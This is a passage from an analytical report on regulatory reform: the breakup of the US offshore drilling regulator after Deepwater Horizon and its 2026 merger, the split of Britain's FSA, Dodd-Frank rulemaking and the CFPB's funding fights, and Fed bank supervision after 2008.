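FERC has considerable power when NERC is slow. It can order a standard on a particular subject, set a deadline, change NERC's procedures and enforce existing standards itself. It also reviews NERC's performance every five years. FERC can write market rules when it finds the existing ones unfair, but it cannot write a reliability standard. If NERC submits a weak standard, FERC can send it back, which leaves the old rules in place, or approve it and order improvements. FERC approved a weak standard for winter protection and ordered improvements, so owners had to start preparing, but closing the loopholes took two more rounds.

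The longer delay, from 2011 to 2021, had a different cause. FERC could have ordered a winter standard at any time in those years but did not. Even Moot, who wanted FERC to defer to NERC on details, thought FERC should demand action on problems that no standard covered.

FERC and NERC also have no authority to order companies to build power plants or lines, or to require a region to have enough generating capacity. This limit matters more now because, as Robb (2026) told Congress on NERC's behalf, demand for electricity is growing faster than supply. NERC can warn of a shortage and require plants to be ready for the cold, but whether more plants are built depends on companies, states and regional markets.

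## Splitting a failed regulator: offshore drilling and British finance

Congress responded to the 2003 blackout by adding a private standards body beneath an existing regulator. When the US offshore drilling regulator failed in 2010, the Interior Department broke it up instead, and Britain broke up its financial regulator in 2013. Both regulators had several duties that competed for their attention, and officials hoped that separate agencies would each do one job properly.

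### One agency for revenue and safety

The federal government controls the seabed from about 3 to at least 200 nautical miles off most of the US coast. Oil companies lease tracts from the Interior Department and pay royalties on what they produce. From 1982 to 2010 a single Interior agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), sold the leases, collected the royalties, approved drilling plans, wrote safety rules and inspected rigs.

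Interior had combined these jobs to stop losing royalties. Two agencies had previously shared the work, and a commission concluded that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Money remained Congress's main complaint about MMS. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, 22 of the hearings at which the agency testified between 1982 and 1995 dealt substantially with offshore regulation, but only one did between 1996 and 2009. In those later years, Congress and presidents of both parties pushed for more drilling, and a 1995 law waived royalties on many deep-water leases.

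Bob Graham and William Reilly, who led the presidential commission on the 2010 spill, told a House committee that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often led MMS to put those goals above safety (*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, 2011). Interior's own review, the *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, found signs of this among the staff. Some environmental specialists reported that managers had changed or played down their findings to speed up approvals, and some employees' bonuses reportedly depended on meeting leasing deadlines.

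### Fifty-five inspectors for 3,000 facilities

MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 54. In the Pacific it had five inspectors for 23 facilities. A consultant had warned the agency in 2007 that offshore leasing had grown by 200% since 1982 and oil production by 185%, while staffing had fallen by 36% since 1983.

The inspectors had no formal training program and took no qualifying exam, while Interior's onshore inspectors went through a certification program that took more than a year. Almost half of the offshore inspectors surveyed said they had not received enough training, and some relied on company employees to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Inspectors worked alone on 41% of offshore inspections in 2009, which made it easier for companies to pressure them. One inspector landed on a platform and found that the operator had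 flown in the inspector's brother to act as its compliance officer.

The law capped fines at $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators were spending $500,000 to $1 million a day to run a facility. Inspectors issued 2,298 citations in 2009 and referred 87 of them for fines. The agency collected $919,000 that year, about what a large facility lost in a one-day shutdown. Inspectors also ordered 121 shutdowns, which companies feared much more than fines.

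MMS adopted many of its technical rules from standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also the industry's main lobbying group. The presidential commission found that API had increasingly set standards that almost any operator could meet, and that the weaknesses of those standards had undermined federal regulation. Oil Change International, which campaigns against the industry, quotes the commission in *API is compromised says Deepwater report*.

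MMS had also tried to make companies adopt safety management systems, like those the FAA later required of airlines. It proposed to require parts of API's own voluntary guidance, and the industry objected. A week after the blowout, Van Ryan (2010) defended API's position in *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, writing that API supported effective safety management but feared the proposed rule would work against it.

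### The blowout

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to seal BP's Macondo well and leave it. Workers had pumped cement to the bottom to keep oil and gas out. They then ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. The results showed that the cement had failed, but the crew read them as a success and removed the heavy drilling fluid that was holding back the oil and gas.

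The explosion killed 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed the well, did not work. About 4.9 million barrels of oil had escaped by the time BP capped the well in July.

Graham and Reilly blamed management failures at BP, at the cement contractor Halliburton and at Transocean, which owned the rig. They also found that no federal regulation specified how to carry out a negative pressure test or what counted as passing. More inspectors might not have helped that night, because MMS did not require them to witness such operations. A clear rule on the test might have helped, and a few capable engineers could have written one.

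### Three agencies from one

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup on May 19, 2010, while oil was still flowing. The revenue staff became a separate office that October. Dividing the rest took until October 2011, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over permits, inspections and safety rules. The table shows who has done each job.

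| Job | 1982–2010 | October 2011 to July 2026 | Under the July 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing and resource management | Minerals Management Service | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Safety rules and inspection | Minerals Management Service | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Royalty collection | Minerals Management Service | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

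More money came with the change. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds, and the administration asked for another $91 million for 2011, including $25 million from higher inspection fees. Congress also let Interior pay its Gulf engineers and geologists up to 25% above the normal federal rate, because oil companies paid much more. GAO later found that the new bureaus were making little use of the other recruitment and retention bonuses available to them.

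Carrigan argues that the breakup was largely symbolic. The royalty collectors had worked from Colorado since the 1980s, far from the drilling staff in the Gulf, so separating them mostly meant renaming them. The agency's worst scandal, in which employees accepted gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts, took place in the revenue division and did not involve rig inspection. Leasing and safety staff, however, depended on each other. A task force identified 49 points where the two new bureaus would have to cooperate, and they continued to share a computer system and a New Orleans office.

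That argument is convincing for royalties but weaker for leasing, because the environmental staff had complained of pressure from colleagues who handled leases and plans. The split could matter for them if it gave them a boss who didn't care about lease sales.

### What became of the drilling rules

Interior first tried to toughen its rules in June 2010, with a directive that required companies to test their blowout equipment and have their chief executives certify compliance. A federal court struck it down that October because the agency had skipped public comment. By then Interior had issued an emergency rule with many of the same requirements. The rule tightened the requirements for well design and made engineers and independent experts check the design and the control equipment.

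Another October 2010 rule made API's guidance on safety management compulsory. The approach grew out of work that MMS and API began together in the early 1990s, and MMS first moved toward a rule in 2006. In 2013 the safety bureau expanded the rule to let any worker stop a dangerous operation and to require independent audits. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), which investigates industrial accidents, still considered the API approach behind these rules outdated.

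Britain had gone further after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It moved responsibility for offshore safety out of its energy ministry and required companies to write a "safety case" for each installation, identifying the major hazards and showing how they control them. Graham and Reilly wanted Interior to add a similar requirement to its detailed rules, but Interior did not adopt a full safety-case system.

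In 2016 the safety bureau issued a broader rule on well control and blowout preventers. The Trump administration loosened it in 2019 and added more standards written by API late in the process, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The Biden administration restored some of the requirements in 2023. The core of the 2010 reforms survived these changes, and in July 2026 Interior said that the well-control, safety-management and independent-verification requirements remained in force.

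### Old weaknesses in a new bureau

The safety bureau roughly doubled its number of inspectors during the 2010s, but had more trouble changing how they worked. Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that the bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures written before the blowout. Reviewers had criticized those procedures in 2010 for not explaining how to plan an investigation or document evidence. The bureau also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, and it had not used the enforcement tools a consultant prepared for it in 2013.

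GAO also found that the bureau had reversed one of its reforms. In 2011 it had made environmental compliance staff report to headquarters, so that regional managers focused on production could not overrule them. In February 2015 it put them back under the regional directors and could not show GAO any analysis behind the decision.

After the spill, Interior also created an investigations unit, and several of its members came from law enforcement. Companies came to see it as a criminal investigator and felt they needed lawyers before answering questions, which made it harder to learn why accidents happened. The FAA had tried to avoid this problem by offering airlines leniency in exchange for reports.

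Training and inspection had lagged too. In 2010 two reviews recommended certifying inspectors, but by 2016 the bureau still had no certification or proficiency exam for them, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls on DOI to evaluate post-Macondo staff upgrade steps*. That year the bureau also halted a trial of inspections aimed at the riskiest platforms. GAO found that headquarters had designed the trial without properly consulting experienced regional staff, who could have spotted its flaws.

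The bureau then made some progress. According to Petroleum News, the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the bureau and found that it had already carried out four of GAO's recommendations. The academy also supported keeping the bureau as a separate agency.

Public attention had faded long before. Congress called the drilling agencies to 14 hearings in 2010 and five in 2012, and by March 2011 Gallup found that Americans favored economic growth over environmental protection by a wider margin than before the spill. The bureau therefore did most of its rebuilding under little political pressure to finish.

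### The merger of 2026

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order on July 10, 2026, that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office stayed separate to avoid a conflict of interest. In the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that the causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster lay mainly with the companies, and that having two bureaus meant duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff.

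The order agrees with the commission on the disaster's direct causes but omits its finding that revenue and permitting had taken priority over safety. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken safety oversight. The order gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement.

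Burgum also told the director to expand the inspection program, which carries out about 12,000 inspections a year on nearly 1,300 structures. But the administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, and a House spending bill would cut the safety bureau's budget by 11%. Merging support offices could save some of that money without losing inspectors, depending on which posts the agency eliminates.

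### Britain's Financial Services Authority

For most of the twentieth century, the Bank of England supervised British banks informally, through personal influence. This lasted until a series of smaller lenders failed in the 1970s, when the Bank reportedly had as few as six people working directly on supervision. Parliament gave it formal responsibility in 1979, as Sam Woods, then head of the country's bank supervisor, recounted in a lecture (Woods (2026), in *Clinical supervision*).

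From 1997 the British government merged banking supervision with the regulation of insurers, brokers and investment firms in a new Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA had to make sure that firms were solvent (prudential regulation) and that they treated customers fairly (conduct regulation). It took a "principles-based" approach, setting broad aims and expecting each firm's board to work out how to meet them. Politicians praised this as "light-touch" regulation that would attract business to London.

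Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that had grown quickly by borrowing from financial markets instead of relying on savers. In early 2006 an FSA panel put it in the lightest category of oversight and extended the interval between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The markets it borrowed from froze in August 2007. The following month it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and customers lined up to withdraw their savings. The government nationalized it in February 2008.

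### What the FSA admitted

The FSA asked its internal auditors to examine how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and published a summary in March 2008. The auditors found that the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank and that those people had not pressed its managers about their business model as markets worsened. Supervisors kept no record of some key meetings, and senior FSA officials took too little interest, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*.

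Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). His caution was fair because, although supervisors could have pressed the bank to hold more cash and borrow for longer periods, few people expected the markets to close altogether.

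The FSA shared the blame with the Treasury and the Bank of England. The three were jointly responsible for financial stability and had known since 2004 that they lacked good ways to deal with a failing bank. They had not made fixing this a priority, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog.

### More intensive supervision

The FSA responded with a "supervisory enhancement programme." It set a minimum number of supervisors for each large firm, hired specialists, had senior managers review the work more often, and paid more attention to whether banks could raise cash in a crisis. Mondo Visione reported that the FSA's board still endorsed principles-based regulation at the time.

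The board lost its confidence in the autumn of 2008, when the government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS. In March 2009 Sants said that people should be "very frightened" of the FSA. Until then its supervisors had mostly checked that banks had suitable systems and controls. They began to challenge banks' business plans and test whether the banks could withstand a severe recession.

That month Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, published a review of the crisis in which he concluded that the agency had given too much weight to conduct and too little to solvency. Complaints about mis-sold products arrive constantly, while a bank can look solvent until just before it fails, so an agency responsible for both can easily neglect solvency.

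### The 2013 division

A new government announced in June 2010 that it would abolish the FSA, and Parliament passed the law to do so in 2012. On April 1, 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, began supervising the soundness of about 1,700 banks, insurers and large investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over supervising how firms treat customers and whether markets are fair, along with the soundness of smaller firms. A new committee at the Bank watches for risks across the financial system. Australia had adopted a similar division, known as "twin peaks," in 1998.

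Reorganizing took almost three years, during which the FSA still had to supervise banks through the euro area's debt crisis. Large banks now answer to two regulators, which must consult each other and sometimes both agree before a bank can appoint a senior executive.

No large British bank has failed since the split, but international rules have also made banks hold far more capital, so this is weak evidence about the new structure. Conduct supervision clearly failed with London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to about 11,600 people and collapsed in January 2019. An independent inquiry led by Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, found that the FCA had not supervised the firm properly, partly because staff did not look beyond the narrow activities it needed permission for. The FCA was not responsible for big banks' solvency, so distraction by that work cannot explain the failure.

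### Making executives answerable

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators found it very hard to penalize the people who had run the failed banks. Decisions had passed through committees, and executives could say that nobody had told them about a problem. By 2013 the FSA had fined only one senior banker over the failures, Peter Cummings of HBOS. That year a parliamentary commission recommended that the law make specific people responsible for specific parts of a bank.

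The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, works in several steps:

- A bank must get the regulators' approval before anyone takes up a senior role, such as chief executive or head of risk.
- Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who is in charge of what.
- If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators look up who was responsible for that area. They can fine or ban that person if they can prove that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.
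- The bank itself must certify every year that less senior employees who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.

Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government reversed the burden of proof before the regime began, after banks objected. It extended the regime to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019.

Woods describes the regime as a way to align executives' incentives with the regulator's. A supervisor sees only a small part of what a large bank does, so it depends on the bank's managers to find and fix most problems. Managers have more reason to do so if they may have to answer for them personally.

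Most of the evidence on the regime's effects comes from firms and their regulators. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. Firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator that its policy isn't working, but many described concrete changes, such as clearer records of who decides what.

The regulators have fined very few people. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had not made sure that a supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration that left many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB itself paid £48.65 million. The small number of cases could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators still struggle to prove individual fault.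 The Abarca case shows that regulators can now penalise a manager for ordinary carelessness in a responsibility assigned in writing, which they could rarely do before.

Firms have complained mostly about slow approvals and paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden. It proposed removing the annual certification requirement from legislation, so that the regulators could design something lighter, and reducing the number of roles that need approval in advance. The regulators proposed smaller changes that did not need a new law, such as giving firms more time to seek approval for a temporary replacement, and planned to adopt them in 2026. The proposals would keep the regime's central idea, that named executives are responsible for named parts of the firm.

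### When a split is worth the cost

Splitting an agency can remove a conflict of purpose if the people with competing goals then have different bosses, budgets and legal duties. The PRA's leaders have a statutory duty to keep banks sound and do not have to deal with mis-sold insurance. Merging the PRA with the FCA again would take an act of Parliament.

The American split did less than the British one to separate the people who set priorities. Both offshore bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, so an official who wanted more leases still oversaw the safety regulator. Graham and Reilly had asked Congress for an independent safety agency, funded by industry and led by a director whose fixed term would outlast a presidency. Congress did not create one. Salazar had split the regulator by order, so Burgum could reverse that with another order.

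Neither split could give regulators the skills they lacked. Northern Rock's supervisors were too few and poorly managed, and the FSA began to correct that two years before the government decided to abolish it. MMS inspectors lacked training, and the fines they could impose were too small. Five years after the breakup, their successors still had no certification, and the maximum fine had risen only to $40,000 a day. Managers spent 17 months dividing MMS and began another internal restructuring in 2013. This left them less time to fix these problems, although GAO did not measure the delay.

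A split can't remove every conflict, either. Woods warned that bank supervision is unusually prone to capture because supervisors deal constantly with skilled executives and partly share the executives' interest in the bank's health. A purely prudential regulator is as exposed to this as the FSA was. Woods proposed training supervisors to think independently and perhaps making supervision a formal profession, like medicine or law.

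## Writing the bank rules after 2008

Britain rebuilt its financial regulation after 2008 mainly by splitting a regulator. The United States abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision but kept its other financial regulators and gave them a long list of rules to write. Congress also created a consumer protection agency with an unusual source of funding.

The crisis had exposed several gaps in the old rules. Swaps are private contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price, an interest rate or an event such as a default. In 2000 Congress had exempted most of them from regulation. The insurer AIG then sold swaps that promised to pay out if mortgage investments went bad, without setting aside enough money for the claims, and the government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. Many of the riskiest home loans came from mortgage companies that no federal agency examined.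 When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, officials had no procedure for closing it in an orderly way, such as the FDIC has for ordinary banks. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban abusive lending by any mortgage company since 1994, but it left that power largely unused until it issued broad rules in July 2008.

### Nearly 400 rules

The Dodd-Frank Act became law on July 21, 2010. Congress set the aims and left much of the detail to regulators. For example, the act required most standard swaps to go through a clearinghouse, which stands between the two sides and pays if one of them defaults. Regulators still had to decide which swaps were standard, which companies were exempt and how much collateral each side had to post.

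The law firm Davis Polk counted 398 rules that the act required. The work fell mostly to the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which oversees national banks), the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and, since the act, most swaps. Congress set deadlines for about 280 of the rules, 221 of them in the first two years, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012). The table shows the regulators' progress by each anniversary.

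| Date | Rules required | Rules final | Deadlines passed | Passed deadlines with no final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 398 | 123 (31%) | 221 | 136 (62%) |
| July 2013 | 398 | 158 (40%) | 279 | 172 (62%) |
| July 2014 | 398 | 208 (52%) | 280 | 127 (45%) |
| July 2016 | 390 | 274 (70%) | 271 | 61 (23%) |

The last column makes the regulators look more punctual over time than they were. Only one more deadline passed between Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) and its *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014), yet the number of missed deadlines fell by 45, evidently because Davis Polk counted a rule that came out late as having met its deadline. The 2013 figure is therefore the better guide, and it means that regulators were late with at least 60% of the rules due by then.

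Deadlines may still have helped. By 2016, regulators had finished 77% of the rules whose deadlines had passed and 54% of the others, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report*. But Congress probably attached deadlines to the rules it cared about most, and in 2013 regulators had finished a slightly smaller share of the rules with passed deadlines than of the rest. After six years, regulators had not yet proposed 80 of the required rules.

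### The Volcker Rule, from statute to final text

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that banks with insured deposits should not speculate in financial markets. Section 619 of the act turned this into a ban on proprietary trading, or buying and selling securities for the bank's own profit instead of for customers. It also limited banks to small stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds.

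Congress made exceptions for useful kinds of trading, and these caused most of the difficulty. One was market making, in which a bank stands ready to buy from and sell to its customers. For example, a bank might buy $50 million of corporate bonds from a pension fund. It is making a market if it expects to resell them to an insurance company next week, but trading for itself if it buys them because it thinks the price will rise. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so the regulators needed a test that did not depend on knowing the trader's intent.

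Five agencies had to write the rule: the three bank regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. A council of regulators had six months to study the question, and the agencies then had nine months to finish, so the final rule was due in October 2011. Four of them published only a draft that month, and the CFTC followed in January 2012. In the draft, which was about 300 pages long, the agencies asked the public more than 1,000 questions because they had not settled many of the hard points.

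The five agencies received more than 18,000 comment letters. Most were form letters, but several hundred were original. Occupy the SEC, a group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests, sent 325 pages urging a stricter rule. Banks warned that the rule would make it harder for companies to sell bonds. Foreign governments complained that the draft let banks trade US government debt but not theirs. Agencies have to respond to significant comments when they issue a final rule, so each serious objection added work for all five.

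Banks also had far more direct access to the regulators than anyone else. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor who went through the agencies' meeting logs, found that financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for more than 90% of the meetings on the rule up to October 2011. Some of this was unavoidable, since the banks had the data and knew how their trading desks worked. But it meant officials heard the industry's account of each technical problem many times before the public saw a draft.

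In May 2012 JPMorgan Chase disclosed that traders in London had lost about $2 billion, a figure that later grew to more than $6 billion, on positions the bank had described as a hedge, meaning a trade that offsets another risk. The draft rule had allowed banks to hedge their overall portfolios. The loss strengthened the case for a narrower hedging exception, and the final rule required each hedge to reduce a specific, identifiable risk.

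The agencies adopted the rule on December 10, 2013, more than two years late, after the Treasury secretary pressed them to finish by the end of the year. For market making, they required each trading desk to set limits based on the demand it reasonably expected from customers. The largest trading banks also had to report regular measurements of their trading, so examiners could look for desks that profited from price movements instead of customers' business. The rule and its explanation filled more than 900 pages.

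The American Bankers Association sued within two weeks. The rule would have forced some small banks to sell certain complex investments at a loss, and in January 2014 the agencies exempted most of those investments. The Federal Reserve gave banks until July 2015 to comply with the trading ban, five years after the act. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and in 2019 the agencies relaxed the tests for market making and short-term trading. The ban remained in place, but examiners have to interpret trading data to apply it, so how well it is enforced depends on how many people at the agencies can do that.

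### Lawsuits and budgets

While the five agencies were still drafting the Volcker Rule, the SEC lost a case that made the agencies more cautious. Dodd-Frank had authorized the SEC to let shareholders nominate directors on a company's own ballot, and the SEC adopted a rule giving this right to investors who had held at least 3% of the shares for three years. Business groups sued, and in July 2011 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the SEC had weighed its costs and benefits poorly. The SEC did not try to write that rule again for a decade. It hired more economists and spent longer analyzing each new rule, which probably improved the rules but delayed them.

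Companies had a reason to sue even when they expected to lose, because a lawsuit could postpone a rule for years. Some groups also sued to speed rules up. An agency that misses a deadline faces no automatic penalty, so an outsider usually has to enforce the deadline. Dodd-Frank required oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments, and the SEC missed the April 2011 deadline for writing the rule. The charity Oxfam sued in May 2012, and the SEC issued the rule that August. The American Petroleum Institute then got a judge to throw the rule out. The SEC adopted a second version in 2016, Congress repealed it in early 2017, and the SEC adopted a third, weaker version in December 2020.

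The CFTC and the SEC, which depended on yearly appropriations, were short of money. Republicans, most of whom had opposed the act, won control of the House in November 2010. For fiscal 2012 the CFTC asked for $308 million and received $205 million, although Congress had just made it responsible for a market several times larger than the futures markets it already regulated. The SEC put off opening several offices that the act required, including one to oversee credit-rating agencies. The three bank regulators did not face this problem because they fund themselves from fees, insurance premiums or, in the Federal Reserve's case, investment income.

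### Why the commodities regulator was faster

The CFTC nevertheless completed a much larger share of its rules than the better-funded agencies. After four years it had completed 50 of its 60 rules (83%), while the bank regulators had completed 70 of 135 (52%) and the SEC 42 of 95 (44%), according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished*. A shortage of money therefore cannot explain much of the difference in speed, and neither can the duty to weigh costs and benefits, which the CFTC also has.

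The CFTC's task was narrower. Nearly all its rules concerned swaps, and it could write most of them alone, while the bank regulators had to agree with one another on many of theirs. The SEC had to write rules on subjects as different as hedge fund registration, credit ratings and executive pay. It oversaw only about 5% of the swaps market, so it could wait to see what the CFTC did, and it did not finish its main swap rules until 2019.

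Leadership also mattered. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman until January 2014, had been a partner at Goldman Sachs and knew the market. He divided the staff into about 30 rule-writing teams, and a majority of the commissioners supported most of what he wanted. The SEC, by contrast, changed chairs twice between the end of 2012 and the spring of 2013.

Writing the rules quickly caused problems, though. In September 2012 a court struck down the CFTC's limits on speculative positions because the commission had not first shown that they were necessary, and the commission did not replace them until 2020. Its staff issued more than 100 letters excusing companies from requirements they could not yet meet. Companies reported their swaps to databases in inconsistent formats, and in 2013 Commissioner Scott O'Malia said that the agency could not find JPMorgan's London trades in the data. Counts of finished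 rules do not reflect these problems. The budget shortfall also mattered more at this stage, because the CFTC needed many analysts to use the reports.

### A consumer bureau with its own income

Before the crisis, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting consumers of financial products (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). The bank regulators among them put this second to keeping banks solvent. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a single agency in 2007, and Dodd-Frank later created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It handles complaints and writes rules on products such as mortgages and credit cards. It also supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, along with mortgage and payday lenders of any size.

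Congress wanted to spare the CFPB the budget fights that the CFTC and SEC face, so it made the Federal Reserve pay whatever the bureau's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), the cap from 2013 was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of $4.98 billion. It therefore started at $598 million and rose each year with an index of employment costs. The Federal Reserve normally hands its surplus to the Treasury, so taxpayers ultimately bear the cost, rather than the firms the bureau oversees, but the congressional appropriations committees have no say over the funding.

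This let the bureau grow quickly. It had 663 employees by the end of September 2011 and 970 a year later, and its yearly funding rose from $32 million in 2010 to $518 million in 2013. About half of its first 500 staff came from other agencies, so many already knew the work, an advantage the FAA had lacked when it hired in bulk in the 1980s. In January 2013, days before the deadline, the CFPB issued rules requiring mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, while regulators were missing most of their Dodd-Frank deadlines.

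Critics argued that the bureau was unaccountable because it had one director and no yearly budget vote. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. A group of payday lenders then argued that the bureau's funding violated the Constitution, which lets the government spend money only under appropriations made by law. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. It held that an appropriation need only identify a source of money and its purpose, so a yearly vote is not necessary. At the time of the ruling, the bureau was near its peak of about 1,750 employees.

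### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The ruling protected the bureau's funding from the courts, but the bureau still received money only when its director requested it. In 2018, during the first Trump administration, an acting director requested nothing for one quarter and spent the bureau's reserves instead. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, and put the White House budget director, Russell Vought, in charge. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau's reserves were excessive and that he would request no more money that year.

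The bureau's new leaders also ordered staff to stop work. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026), a review by the inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the bureau, found that most of the bureau's functions generally ceased for about a month. Managers moved to cancel almost all of the bureau's 525 contracts, including the one for its complaint database. For more than two weeks, complaints did not reach the companies concerned. The employees who would have noticed were under orders not to work and discovered the problem only when they returned in March.

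In April 2025 the bureau tried to lay off about 87% of its staff. The employees' union had already sued, and federal judges blocked the layoffs and reversed the dismissal of 182 probationary and temporary employees. The inspector general found that the workforce cuts therefore had limited effect and that the stop-work orders did more damage. The bureau still changed its priorities. It opened two new enforcement investigations between February 2025 and January 2026, and its examiners were not due to begin new examinations until May 2026.

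Congress cut the bureau's funding more permanently in July 2025, through a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The law lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses, which reduced that year's limit from $823 million to $446 million. The administration then argued that the bureau could not draw money while the Federal Reserve was running a loss. A judge rejected the argument in December 2025, and Vought requested $145 million the following month. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 another judge ruled the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional, and that two others had reached similar decisions.

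The CFPB also used the lower cap to justify layoffs. In its new March 2026 plan, it argued that complying with the law without cutting staff would be "mathematically impossible", since salaries and benefits in its last budget under Biden came to $526 million and the new limit was $467 million. The plan would have removed about two-thirds of the workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, calculated in *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB* that supervision would lose 85% of its posts and enforcement 80%.

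The bureau's finances did not require cuts that deep. Its staff had already shrunk by a third since 2024, to 1,174 employees in late March 2026. In July its finance chief told the court that it could run indefinitely at that staffing level if costs rose no faster than the employment index, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026) reported. The new cap would prevent the bureau from growing back to its earlier size, but it does not require further layoffs.

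An appeals court stopped the administration from immediately carrying out the March plan, and in July the bureau and the union agreed to pause the case. Trump had nominated Brian Johnson to run the bureau. Johnson, a Capital One executive, was its deputy director in the first Trump administration. A Senate committee approved him 13 to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). If the full Senate confirms him, he will decide whether to pursue the layoffs. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by January 3, 2027, the judge will consider whether to extend the pause.

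The courts have kept most of the CFPB's remaining staff in their jobs but have much less influence over the work they do. Associated Press' *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) described the bureau in June as largely inoperable since early 2025. Dodd-Frank requires the CFPB to run a complaints unit and certain offices, such as one for military families, and these duties are specific enough for judges to enforce. But the act sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. The 1991 banking law requires regulators to examine insured banks on site every 12 or 18 months, depending on a bank's size and condition, so a regulator that stopped would be breaking a specific rule.

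## Rebuilding bank supervision after 2008

The 1991 banking law requires examiners to visit every insured bank, but a visit achieves little if they miss the main danger or hesitate to report it. Federal Reserve examiners had worked inside the largest US banks throughout the housing boom, yet the Treasury had to put more than $200 billion into hundreds of banks in 2008 and 2009. The Federal Reserve wrote its share of the Dodd-Frank rules and, at the same time, tried to make its supervision of the largest banks tougher and better informed.

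The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the US central bank. Its Board of Governors in Washington is responsible for supervising banks' parent companies and some of the banks themselves. Twelve regional Reserve Banks do the daily supervision, each in its own district.

### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 the New York Fed, which oversees most of the giant banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, why its supervisors had done so little before the crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen employees and delivered a draft report that August. Employees said examiners deferred to bankers, partly because they depended on them for information, and one described seeing this capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. They also said colleagues were afraid to contradict their bosses. Meetings aimed for consensus, which softened criticism before it reached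 a bank.

The New York Fed never formally adopted or published Beim's draft, but it became public through the commission that investigated the crisis. Its evidence comes from interviews at a single Reserve Bank, so it cannot show how common the problem was, but it is unusually direct because the employees were criticizing their own institution.

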